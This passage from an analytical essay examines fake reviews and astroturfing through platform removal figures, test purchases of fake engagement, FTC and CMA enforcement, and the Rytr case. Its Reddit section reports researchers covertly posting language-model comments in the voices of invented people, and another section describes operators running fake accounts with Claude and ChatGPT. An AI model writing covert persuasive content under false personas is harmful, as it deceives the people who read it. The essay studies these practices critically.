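Platforms sometimes explain why their removal figures change. Google removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the fall to people going out less and writing fewer reviews. Yelp closed 49% more accounts for trading reviews and similar activity in 2025, and attributes the increase to an investigation it had started to find such accounts.

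Different counts from the same platform can also move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reviews Google blocked or removed rose by about a fifth, while the number of accounts it restricted fell from more than 900,000 to about 782,000. Google may have faced more abuse from fewer accounts, or it may have changed how readily it restricts accounts.

A platform's total also rises when it removes more honest reviews, and none of the counts in the table comes with a false positive rate. Totals for AI-written reviews are especially poor evidence of fraud. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers polishing their prose.

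### What disappears from Google Maps

Outsiders can count the published reviews that disappear. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software. Every morning for two weeks in August 2026, the company collected all the reviews of about 9,000 randomly chosen businesses in the United States and Europe, none of them chosen for being its clients. Of 25,895 new reviews, 1.95% disappeared within seven days.

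If that rate held for all of the roughly one billion reviews Google publishes in a year, about 20 million would disappear in their first week. That is about 7% of the 292 million that Google says it blocked or removed, which fits Google's statement that it stops most such reviews before publication. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two weeks, seven industries and mostly businesses with at least 100 reviews. It would also have missed any review that appeared and disappeared between two morning checks.

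The study could not identify which reviews were fake. One-star reviews, reviews by first-time posters and reviews of businesses with near-perfect ratings were the most likely to be deleted. Businesses have a reason to report one-star reviews, so some deleted reviews were probably honest complaints.

Even so, the deletion rate limits how many fakes Google could have caught after publication. If 5% of newly published reviews were fake, at least 61% of those fakes survived the week, even if every deleted review was fake. But if only 2% were fake, Google could have removed nearly all of them. We therefore can't estimate the survival rate without an independent estimate of how many published reviews are fake.

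Older reviews rarely disappeared. Only 4,590 of the nearly 4.9 million reviews in the study, old and new, were deleted during the fortnight (about 0.1%), and a third of those deletions came from mass removals at six brands. Google either rechecked few old reviews in those two weeks or found few to remove.

### Buying fakes to see what happens

An investigator who buys fake reviews knows which posts a platform should remove. The British consumer group Which? bought some for an invented company called Gold Lion Labs, apparently in 2022. Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that a broker got 11 five-star reviews onto Facebook in one day and 19 onto Google within a week. Trustpilot took longer, but after three weeks the company had 19 five-star reviews there and a score of 4.6, compared with a category average of 3.6.

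One of the Trustpilot reviews read, in French, "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" A second reviewer posted the same text within two days. Both the content and the duplication should have been easy to catch, yet the reviews got past the checks with no need for a language model. The 19 Facebook profiles that praised Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed 168 other businesses in common, forming the kind of dense block that network detectors look for.

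After Which? reported 29 fake reviewers to Facebook, Facebook first removed 18 and took more than a month to remove the rest. The investigation covers only one broker and is too old to show how these platforms perform now. It also doesn't show what share of the broker's reviews stayed up, because Walsh does not say how many the broker tried to post.

A larger and more recent test, run for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in late 2025, covered social media. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe buying fake comments, likes, shares, views and followers for 126 posts they had created. They identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered the orders.

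| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake activity still up after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The study gives different figures for TikTok's remaining activity in a table and in the text, presumably because one is a misprint.

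On average, platforms removed 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in the previous round in 2024. Because the researchers knew how many fakes they had bought, the increase is much better evidence of improved detection than a rise in a platform's own count. Adding Bluesky in 2025 does not explain the increase, because the average without Bluesky is almost the same.

Removing accounts did not always remove what they had posted. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the activity in place. A platform that reports only how many accounts it closes could therefore make its enforcement look much more effective than it is.

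User reports led to few further removals. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the remaining accounts to the platforms, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers sent it directly, but not from the others.

Comments made up less than a fifth of the purchases, and the sellers offered cheap bulk activity. An operator who builds accounts slowly and posts little would probably avoid removal for longer. The test is therefore best read as a measure of how platforms handle crude manipulation, much of which still stays up for at least a month.

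### Lawsuits against brokers

A lawsuit can threaten a fake-review broker's whole business, while deleting a review only loses the broker one sale. Amazon took legal action against more than 150 people and businesses over fake reviews in 2023, in the United States, China and Europe. In October 2024 it sued the operators of Bigboostup.com. Its legal actions in 2025 closed more than 100 websites that offered fake reviews or targeted its customers with scams, according to Etemaad Daily's *Amazon blocks millions of fake reviews*.

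A reported shutdown doesn't necessarily mean that a fake review broker has stopped. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn’t*, an undated article on a blog for online sellers, describes visiting the website of a broker that Amazon said it had shut down and finding it still running. For $5 plus the price of the product, the broker supplied a buyer who ordered it within days and left five stars. This single purchase shows only that one broker was still operating.

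Trustpilot had more success with the broker in the Which? investigation. The broker stopped selling Trustpilot reviews after a cease-and-desist letter. But it had also sold reviews on Facebook and Google, and a threat from one platform gives it little reason to stop selling on the others.

The price of a review would be a better measure of deterrence than the number of closed websites. If lawsuits drive some brokers out of business or make them more cautious, the remaining brokers should charge more. The kettle seller in the earlier example made $3.99 per post with cheap writing, so an extra $5 in broker's fees would mean a loss. If new brokers quickly replace the old ones at the same price, the lawsuits have changed little for sellers.

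Platforms also depend on each other, because brokers often recruit on one site to manipulate another. In 2025 Yelp sent more than 1,020 reports of suspected review trading to sites such as Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, and 60% led those sites to remove content. Amazon, Tripadvisor, Trustpilot and three other companies founded the Coalition for Trusted Reviews to share detection methods. Neither Meta, which owns Facebook, nor Google was among the founders, although brokers recruit on Facebook and sell reviews on Google.

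### What platforms gain from enforcement

Platforms lose trust when fake reviews mislead customers, but they can also earn money from the sales. Amazon takes a commission from both honest sellers and those who buy fake reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that, in research by Gandhi and colleagues, sellers who bought fake reviews sold 27.2% more units on average, while honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer.

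In the researchers' model, quietly removing fake reviews is the worst policy for Amazon's short-run revenue. Amazon loses the extra sales the fakes generated, and shoppers who don't know about the removals trust the remaining reviews no more than before. The most profitable policy would be to convince the public that Amazon polices fakes heavily while blocking only enough of them to remain credible.

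This short-run loss is compatible with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that fake reviews leave Amazon worse off in the long run. Most of the benefit of removing them comes from shoppers' trust, which may take a long time to recover, so a company that looks only a few months ahead has much less reason to act.

None of this shows that Amazon deliberately removes fewer fake reviews than it could. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fakes up, but Osborne notes that the Bureau has made no finding. The model is still a reason to be cautious about large removal totals, since a platform would want to publicise them whether it was removing most fakes or just enough to seem trustworthy.

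Penalties that customers can see hurt a cheating business more than deleting its fake reviews does. Tripadvisor lowers offenders' rankings for a year and puts a red badge on the pages of repeat offenders, Foley told CNBC. Business Quarter reports that Trustpilot had 10,338 active consumer warnings in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Warnings help only if shoppers notice them and the platform corrects the score. Which? found a business on Trustpilot that carried a warning for misleading behaviour but still scored 4.9 from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed anything else left 91% of its five-star ratings.

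### The Reddit experiment

In a field test of political comments, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. Users of the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Language models wrote more than 1,700 comments for the accounts, some in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after widespread criticism the researchers decided not to publish their results formally.

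In the draft results, AI comments based only on the original post earned deltas about 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for comments tailored to the poster's likely age, politics and other traits, which a model guessed from their posting history. Ordinary users' comments earned deltas about 3% of the time. Many of those comments probably took little effort, so the comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage over a person who is trying to persuade.

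In a third version, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas, a simple form of reward optimisation. Its comments earned deltas only about 9% of the time. The versions may have differed in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that the fine-tuning lowered the rate. But Hackenburg and colleagues similarly gained almost nothing by training models to imitate successful conversations.

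The researchers reported that forum users never said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit said afterwards that its systems had detected many of the accounts. If so, the accounts and their behaviour were easier to detect than the writing. But the public learned of the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it.

### Influence operations that companies exposed

Companies that run language models or social networks have exposed real campaigns, most of which had small audiences. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert operations that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

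Meta published details of one of these operations in the same month, after removing 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts that it linked to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and other concerned citizens, and left comments, probably AI-written, under posts by politicians and news outlets. The network's Facebook pages had about 500 followers and its Instagram accounts had about 2,000. Some real users replied that the comments were propaganda.

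Follower counts understate the reach of such comments, because anyone reading a popular news page can see what strangers write underneath. Follower counts better measure whether the fake personas had gained a following of their own, which these had not.

In June 2025, OpenAI described another operation, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players resist the Chinese Communist Party. The operation then used ChatGPT to write an article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash. The article could cite the comments as evidence of public opinion even if none of them had persuaded anyone.

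Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. The operation used Claude to write comments and to choose when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the operation's posts went viral. Its accounts seemed designed to build relationships over a long period, much as Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do.

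OpenAI and Anthropic could see what the operators asked their models to do, and Meta could see how accounts behaved together, but outside readers have neither kind of evidence. The small audiences may also reflect which campaigns get caught, since an operation that blends in well is less likely to appear in a company's report. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that newer fake accounts use AI-written text to join existing conversations instead of posting spam in bulk.

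### Has anyone used reward optimisation for fake opinions?

No public evidence shows that any of these operators trained a model on a reward for persuasion or sentiment. Their known methods were simpler, such as asking a chatbot for comments and posting them. The brokers and sellers in the review cases mostly relied on hired or refunded people. The closest known case is Meta's trial, which involved open advertisements.

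The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has used reward optimisation for fake reviews or astroturfing. OpenAI and Anthropic can see requests to their models, but an operator who trains a freely available model on private computers would not appear in their records. A platform sees only the finished post, which looks the same whether it was the model's first draft or the best of a thousand. Even if a platform exposed an operator's whole network, it would probably need leaked files, seized computers or a former employee to learn how the operator had trained the model.

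The absence of any confirmed reward-optimised campaign is stronger evidence that none exists if a real one would probably be exposed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one exists. If a real campaign had an 80% chance of being exposed along with its training method, the absence of a confirmed case would lower that estimate to 17%. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the estimate would fall only to 47%. The lower chance of exposure seems more realistic because outsiders can see so little.

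A better reason to expect few such campaigns so far is economic. A broker gains much more from cheap writing and accounts that avoid removal than from slightly more persuasive text, and the Reddit researchers' fine-tuned model did worse than their simpler versions. Operators probably already use milder forms of optimisation, since they can easily ask a chatbot to write ten drafts and score them, then post the highest-scoring one.

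## Consumer-protection rules and cases

Regulators can demand emails, invoices and customer lists that platforms and outside researchers rarely see. Premise 5 of the flood argument is that enforcement still does not deter people from buying and selling fake opinions. Whether that is true depends on how often regulators act, how much money they collect, and whether they can reach the people responsible.

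### What the American rule bans

The FTC's rule on reviews has been in force since October 21, 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies, attaches the full text. The rule bans writing, selling or buying false reviews, and paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment. It also bans reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the business, and supposedly independent review sites that a seller controls. Businesses may not threaten critics with groundless lawsuits, or hide bad reviews while claiming to show them all. The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers, views or comments to exaggerate someone's importance for a commercial purpose.

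The FTC's rule counts a star rating without text as a review, so it still applies to a broker who sells only star ratings. The FTC considered a ban on moving old reviews to a different product but left that section of the final rule blank.

The rule does not mention AI. The FTC does not have to prove who or what wrote a review, so the weaknesses of text detectors matter much less in court than on a platform.

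A business that buys a false review breaks the rule only if it "knew or should have known" that the review was false. For example, a seller who has sold 20 kettles and receives 200 five-star reviews from a broker should have known. The ban on writing, creating or selling false reviews has no such condition. But to win civil penalties, the government must also show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances made this fairly clear. A company that has received a warning letter would find it hard to claim that it did not know.

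The maximum penalty was still $53,088 per violation in October 2026, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a court counted each review as a separate violation, a hundred fake reviews could cost a business $5.3 million. The rule does not make a platform liable for buying or spreading reviews when it merely hosts other people's, so it gives Amazon or Google no duty to look for fakes.

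### Cases under the rule

The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. *Seeing Stars*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, points out that the letters imposed no penalty and that the recipients were not publicly known. The firm knew of no other significant activity under the rule before April 2026, when the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements to make children taller.

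The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website, and that the company gave customers free or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews. TruHeight also allegedly used fake social media profiles, run by bots, to post software-generated comments on its own Facebook and Instagram pages. It had bought more than 150 of these profiles, according to *Ad or Not*, an article by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Of the cases under the rule, this one is closest to automated fake opinion, but the profiles praised one company on its own pages, and the FTC did not allege reward optimisation. The FTC imposed a $4 million judgment, which also covered unsupported health claims, and settled for $750,000 because TruHeight and its owners could not pay the rest.

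A month later, the Justice Department and Illinois's attorney general sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company invented thousands of local repair businesses and made up addresses and happy customers for them. One address belonged to a doughnut shop and another to a fountain in a town square. The company allegedly took tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 people, and often sent unqualified workers or nobody.

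The evidence that the reviews were fake comes from several kinds of record:

- A customer called Lance Smith gave five stars to 29 contractors in different cities at around the same time. All 29 were invented businesses, and the company's customer database had no record of him.
- Several of his reviews used nearly the same phrases, and one reply from a supposed owner thanked "James".
- Of 42 reviews for a business supposedly in Pennsylvania, 16 came from accounts with email addresses in Peru, Thailand or Kenya.
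- Twelve five-star reviews of the company's app came from accounts that someone had created at a single internet address.
- The company admitted knowing that outside contractors had posted reviews "not legitimately produced by customers".

Better software could vary the wording and avoid thanking the wrong person, but it could not add Lance Smith to the customer database. Investigators can check that database, although a platform normally cannot.

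The new rule does not cover Lance Smith's 29 reviews, which appeared nine months before it took effect. Had the rule applied, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.5 million. The FTC can still challenge the reviews under its older power to stop deceptive business practices, and it alleges that the company continued to post fake reviews after the rule took effect. The company had received a formal demand for information in February 2024, so if the allegation is true, it continued despite knowing about the investigation.

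Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* treats the two cases and the ten letters as a sign that enforcement is increasing. Two later cases also involve reviews, though it is unclear whether the FTC used the rule in either. According to the FTC (2026), a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, in October 2026. *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) mentions deceptive review practices but does not name the rule. In November, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over its claims about shipping, cotton and reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews and that the company does not admit liability. The payment was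 far larger than TruHeight's, but reviews were only one part of the case.

### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

Regulators could reach many fake reviewers at once by suing the company whose software writes the reviews. The FTC tried this in September 2024 with Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. The service had more than 40 uses, including emails and advertisements, but the FTC objected to one called "Testimonial & Review". According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

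The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also argued that offering its review-writing tool was an unfair practice, because the tool could produce unlimited reviews with no regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC issued a final order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or advertised for that purpose. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

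The order lasted a year before Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set it aside in December 2025 with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. It also argues that Rytr had never broken the law.

The best argument for liability is the complaint's allegation, recounted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, that the tool often invented specific and important details unrelated to the user's input. A customer who typed a few words could get back an account of things that had never happened to her. The FTC under its previous chair, Lina Khan, concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews in bulk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates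 Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Truth in Advertising, which commented on the proposed order, describes the output on its page *Rytr* as "genuine-sounding yet wholly fabricated".

In the 2025 order, the commissioners replied that courts and the FTC have held a supplier responsible for a customer's deception when the supplier creates the deceptive material itself, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. They argued that Rytr fitted none of these descriptions. Its customers, not Rytr, would have done any deceiving, and a real customer could use the tool for a first draft and edit it. Although Rytr's records showed that some people had generated huge numbers of reviews, the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any illegal use.

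Under the unfairness theory, the FTC had to show that the tool caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The commissioners found no adequate evidence of injury and said the complaint had ignored the benefits of writing reviews quickly. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the same reasoning would condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

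The commissioners' point about publication is strong, because a review that stays on a subscriber's computer deceives nobody. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil does not invent the experience being reviewed, and its maker cannot see that one buyer has written thousands of reviews. Nobody has thousands of genuine experiences to review in a month, though a marketing agency might draft that many for clients. It seems reasonable to expect a company that can see such volumes to ask whether the reviews are genuine, and to hold it liable if it learns they are not and does nothing. The 2025 order allows for this, since it accepts that knowledge can make a supplier responsible.

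In another 2024 case, the FTC used the same "means and instrumentalities" theory against Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. But Sitejabber allegedly inflated its clients' average ratings and review counts itself, supplying the deceptive material and not just a tool for making it.

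Even if the order against Rytr had stayed in force, it would probably have had little effect on the supply of fake reviews. A subscriber could ask a general-purpose chatbot for the same review, and a broker could run a free model on its own computer. People who post such reviews remain liable, and the FTC said it would continue to pursue those who use AI to deceive.

### Paid reviews and stolen names

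The Roomster case shows what investigators can prove when the seller of fake reviews cooperates. In 2022, before the rule existed, the FTC and six states sued Roomster, a website for finding rooms and flatmates. They alleged that it had advertised fake listings and bought more than 20,000 fake app reviews from Jonathan Martinez. The case drew on payments and emails between Roomster and Martinez, not on inferences from the style of the reviews. Martinez paid $100,000, agreed to help the investigators, and had to tell Apple and Google which reviews and accounts were fake. Roomster and its owners settled in 2023 for $47.1 million, but had to pay only $1.6 million because they could not afford the rest.

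The largest proven case of American astroturfing concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that spent $4.2 million and produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. A college student used software to submit another 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

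The investigators could not tell from identical wording which comments were fake, so they used subpoenas to obtain internal emails, invoices, bank records and the data behind the comments. The industry campaign had paid marketing companies to find people who would agree to add their names to comments. Several of these companies attached real people's names and addresses without asking, and one used details that hackers had stolen and put online. Three companies agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million in total, and three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000.

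The broadband companies themselves paid no penalty. The attorney general found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but did not find that the companies directly knew of the fraud. A sponsor can remain ignorant of how the comments were produced when its contractor hires another contractor. The FTC's "should have known" test partly addresses this problem for product reviews, but the rule does not cover comments to a government agency.

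Language models would change the text in such a campaign much more than the other evidence. The contractors could now word each of the 8.5 million comments differently, but they would still have invoices, and the people whose names they used would still say they had never agreed. The campaign would be harder to notice. Investigators would also have less evidence if one person ran it alone with free software, as the student did, because there would be no contractor to subpoena.

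### Britain, Europe and Canada

British law puts more responsibility on platforms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The CMA, Britain's consumer regulator, previously had to go to court, but it can now decide itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

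The CMA obtained undertakings from the two largest platforms under the older law. In January 2025, Google promised to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that use fake reviews and to stop those businesses receiving new reviews. It can also delete all of a repeat offender's reviews for six months or more. In June 2025, Amazon promised to improve its detection and to ban sellers and reviewers who break the rules. It also promised to act against sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different one, a practice the FTC left out of its rule. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. The CMA had opened its formal investigation in 2021, about four years before it obtained the undertakings.

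A warning on a café's profile may deter its owner more than a fine, because customers see it and the CMA does not have to find the café or take it to court. But it depends on Google correctly identifying who bought the reviews. If Google gets this wrong, it penalises an honest business without a hearing, and a rival could deliberately cause this by buying fake reviews for that business.

In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations under its new powers into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. The investigations concern practices such as leaving out bad reviews, asking staff to write good ones and offering customers discounts for five-star reviews. The targets are established companies with British offices, bank accounts and reputations, which makes them the easiest to punish.

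The European Union requires traders that display reviews to explain whether and how they check that the reviewers bought or used the product. A trader that does no checks can comply by saying so. But a trader that presents reviews as coming from real customers must have taken reasonable steps to check that they do. EU law also bans writing or commissioning false reviews. Shortly before these rules took effect in May 2022, the European Commission and national authorities examined 223 websites. They could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure that reviews were authentic. The required explanations help regulators more than shoppers, because few shoppers will read them and regulators can hold companies to what they have written.

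Canada's inquiry into Amazon remains open and has made no finding against the company. If the Competition Bureau proved deceptive marketing, the penalty could reach three times what Amazon gained from it, or 3% of its worldwide revenue if the gain could not be calculated. Some suspect that platforms profit from the fake reviews they leave up, and a penalty based on gain would target any such profit.

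### What a penalty adds to the cost of a review

Suppose the penalty for a fake review is $50,000, a little below the American maximum, and the chance of paying it is one in 10,000. The expected penalty is then $5 per review. The invented kettle seller and café, which each made $3.99 per post with cheap writing, would instead lose $1.01 per post on average. Enforcement could therefore deter ordinary fakes even if regulators penalised only a tiny share of them.

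The result depends on offenders paying $50,000 per review, and so far they have paid much less. Roomster paid about 3% of its settlement and TruHeight about 19%. If Roomster's $1.6 million covered only the 20,000 reviews from Martinez, it paid $80 for each. The table shows how much the amount paid affects the result.

| What a caught seller pays per review | Expected cost at one in 10,000 | Chance of paying that wipes out a $3.99 profit |
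|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5.00 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 19% of that, as with TruHeight | $0.94 | 1 in 2,350 |
| 3.4% of that, as with Roomster | $0.17 | 1 in 430 |
| $80, Roomster's payment per review | Less than 1 cent | 1 in 20 |

Martinez paid $100,000, which is at most $5 per review, the same amount as in the example. But he paid it after the authorities had caught him. A broker who expected to pay $5 per review if caught, and thought the chance of that was one in 100, would add five cents to the price of each review.

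An expected penalty of $5 per fake review would also do little to deter a seller whose next review is unusually valuable. Two fakes could lift the café's rating over a rounding point and bring in at least $12,500 a year in revenue. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, an expected penalty of $10 would not deter the owner. Penalties of this size would mainly discourage sellers from buying many reviews that each earn a few dollars.

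An average can also misrepresent how people respond to risk. Regulators prosecute businesses, not individual reviews, so most sellers will pay no penalty, though a few may lose everything. A one-in-1,000 chance of ruin may frighten a restaurant owner with a house and a reputation to lose. A seller who plans to abandon the company can ignore any part of a penalty that exceeds the company's assets.

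### Sellers and brokers out of reach

Since 2023, the American INFORM Consumers Act has made anonymous marketplace sellers easier to identify. It requires online marketplaces to verify the identity, bank details and tax number of anyone who makes at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. But a new seller can stay below the threshold while buying its first reviews, which are often the most useful. Verification also helps only if the details lead to somebody with assets, and a seller can register a company that owns nothing but its inventory.

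The FTC can sue foreign businesses whose conduct harms Americans, but a US judgment is of little use against a broker who keeps their money abroad, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties. Regulators are more likely to collect from foreign sellers than from foreign brokers, because a marketplace or payment company often holds a seller's recent earnings, which a court can freeze. A regulator in the broker's own country may also be able to find them. Singapore's regulator found a man who had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. However, brokers can choose to operate from countries where no regulator is looking for them.

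Premise 5 is therefore too strong for businesses with assets and a reputation to protect, which can lose far more than they gain from a fake review. It is close to true for disposable sellers and foreign brokers. It is too early to tell whether the American rule has reduced fake reviews, because the rule is new and there have been few cases under it. If brokers started charging American clients more than others for the same review, that would be good evidence that they took the rule seriously.

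### Political astroturfing and free speech

The United States can regulate product reviews partly because the First Amendment gives false advertising almost no protection. It protects political speech much more strongly. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, on the grounds that people may have good reasons to hide their names, such as fear of retaliation. In 2012 it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A general ban on posting political opinions under an invented name would probably fail for similar reasons.

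Legislators can still forbid narrower kinds of deception. The net neutrality cases succeeded because the marketing companies had used real people's names without permission and cheated their own clients. Courts have also accepted rules that require sponsors of political advertisements to identify themselves. A disclosure rule for astroturfing could require a campaign to name its sponsor without restricting what it says, and supporters could still post templates under their own names. Such a rule would be difficult to write because it must define a campaign widely enough to cover hidden sponsors without including a dozen neighbours who share the cost of a website.

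Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are substantially not the work of a person, so it probably does not cover somebody who copies text from a chatbot into an ordinary account. It also does not cover comments on a proposed regulation, which were the target of the largest proven campaign.

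Governments could use stricter rules against real opposition. Officials who dislike a protest often call it artificial, and a law against coordinated opinion would let them investigate its organisers and demand its members' names. American law does little to deter political campaigns that invent supporters instead of stealing real identities, and much of that gap results from protecting anonymous speech.
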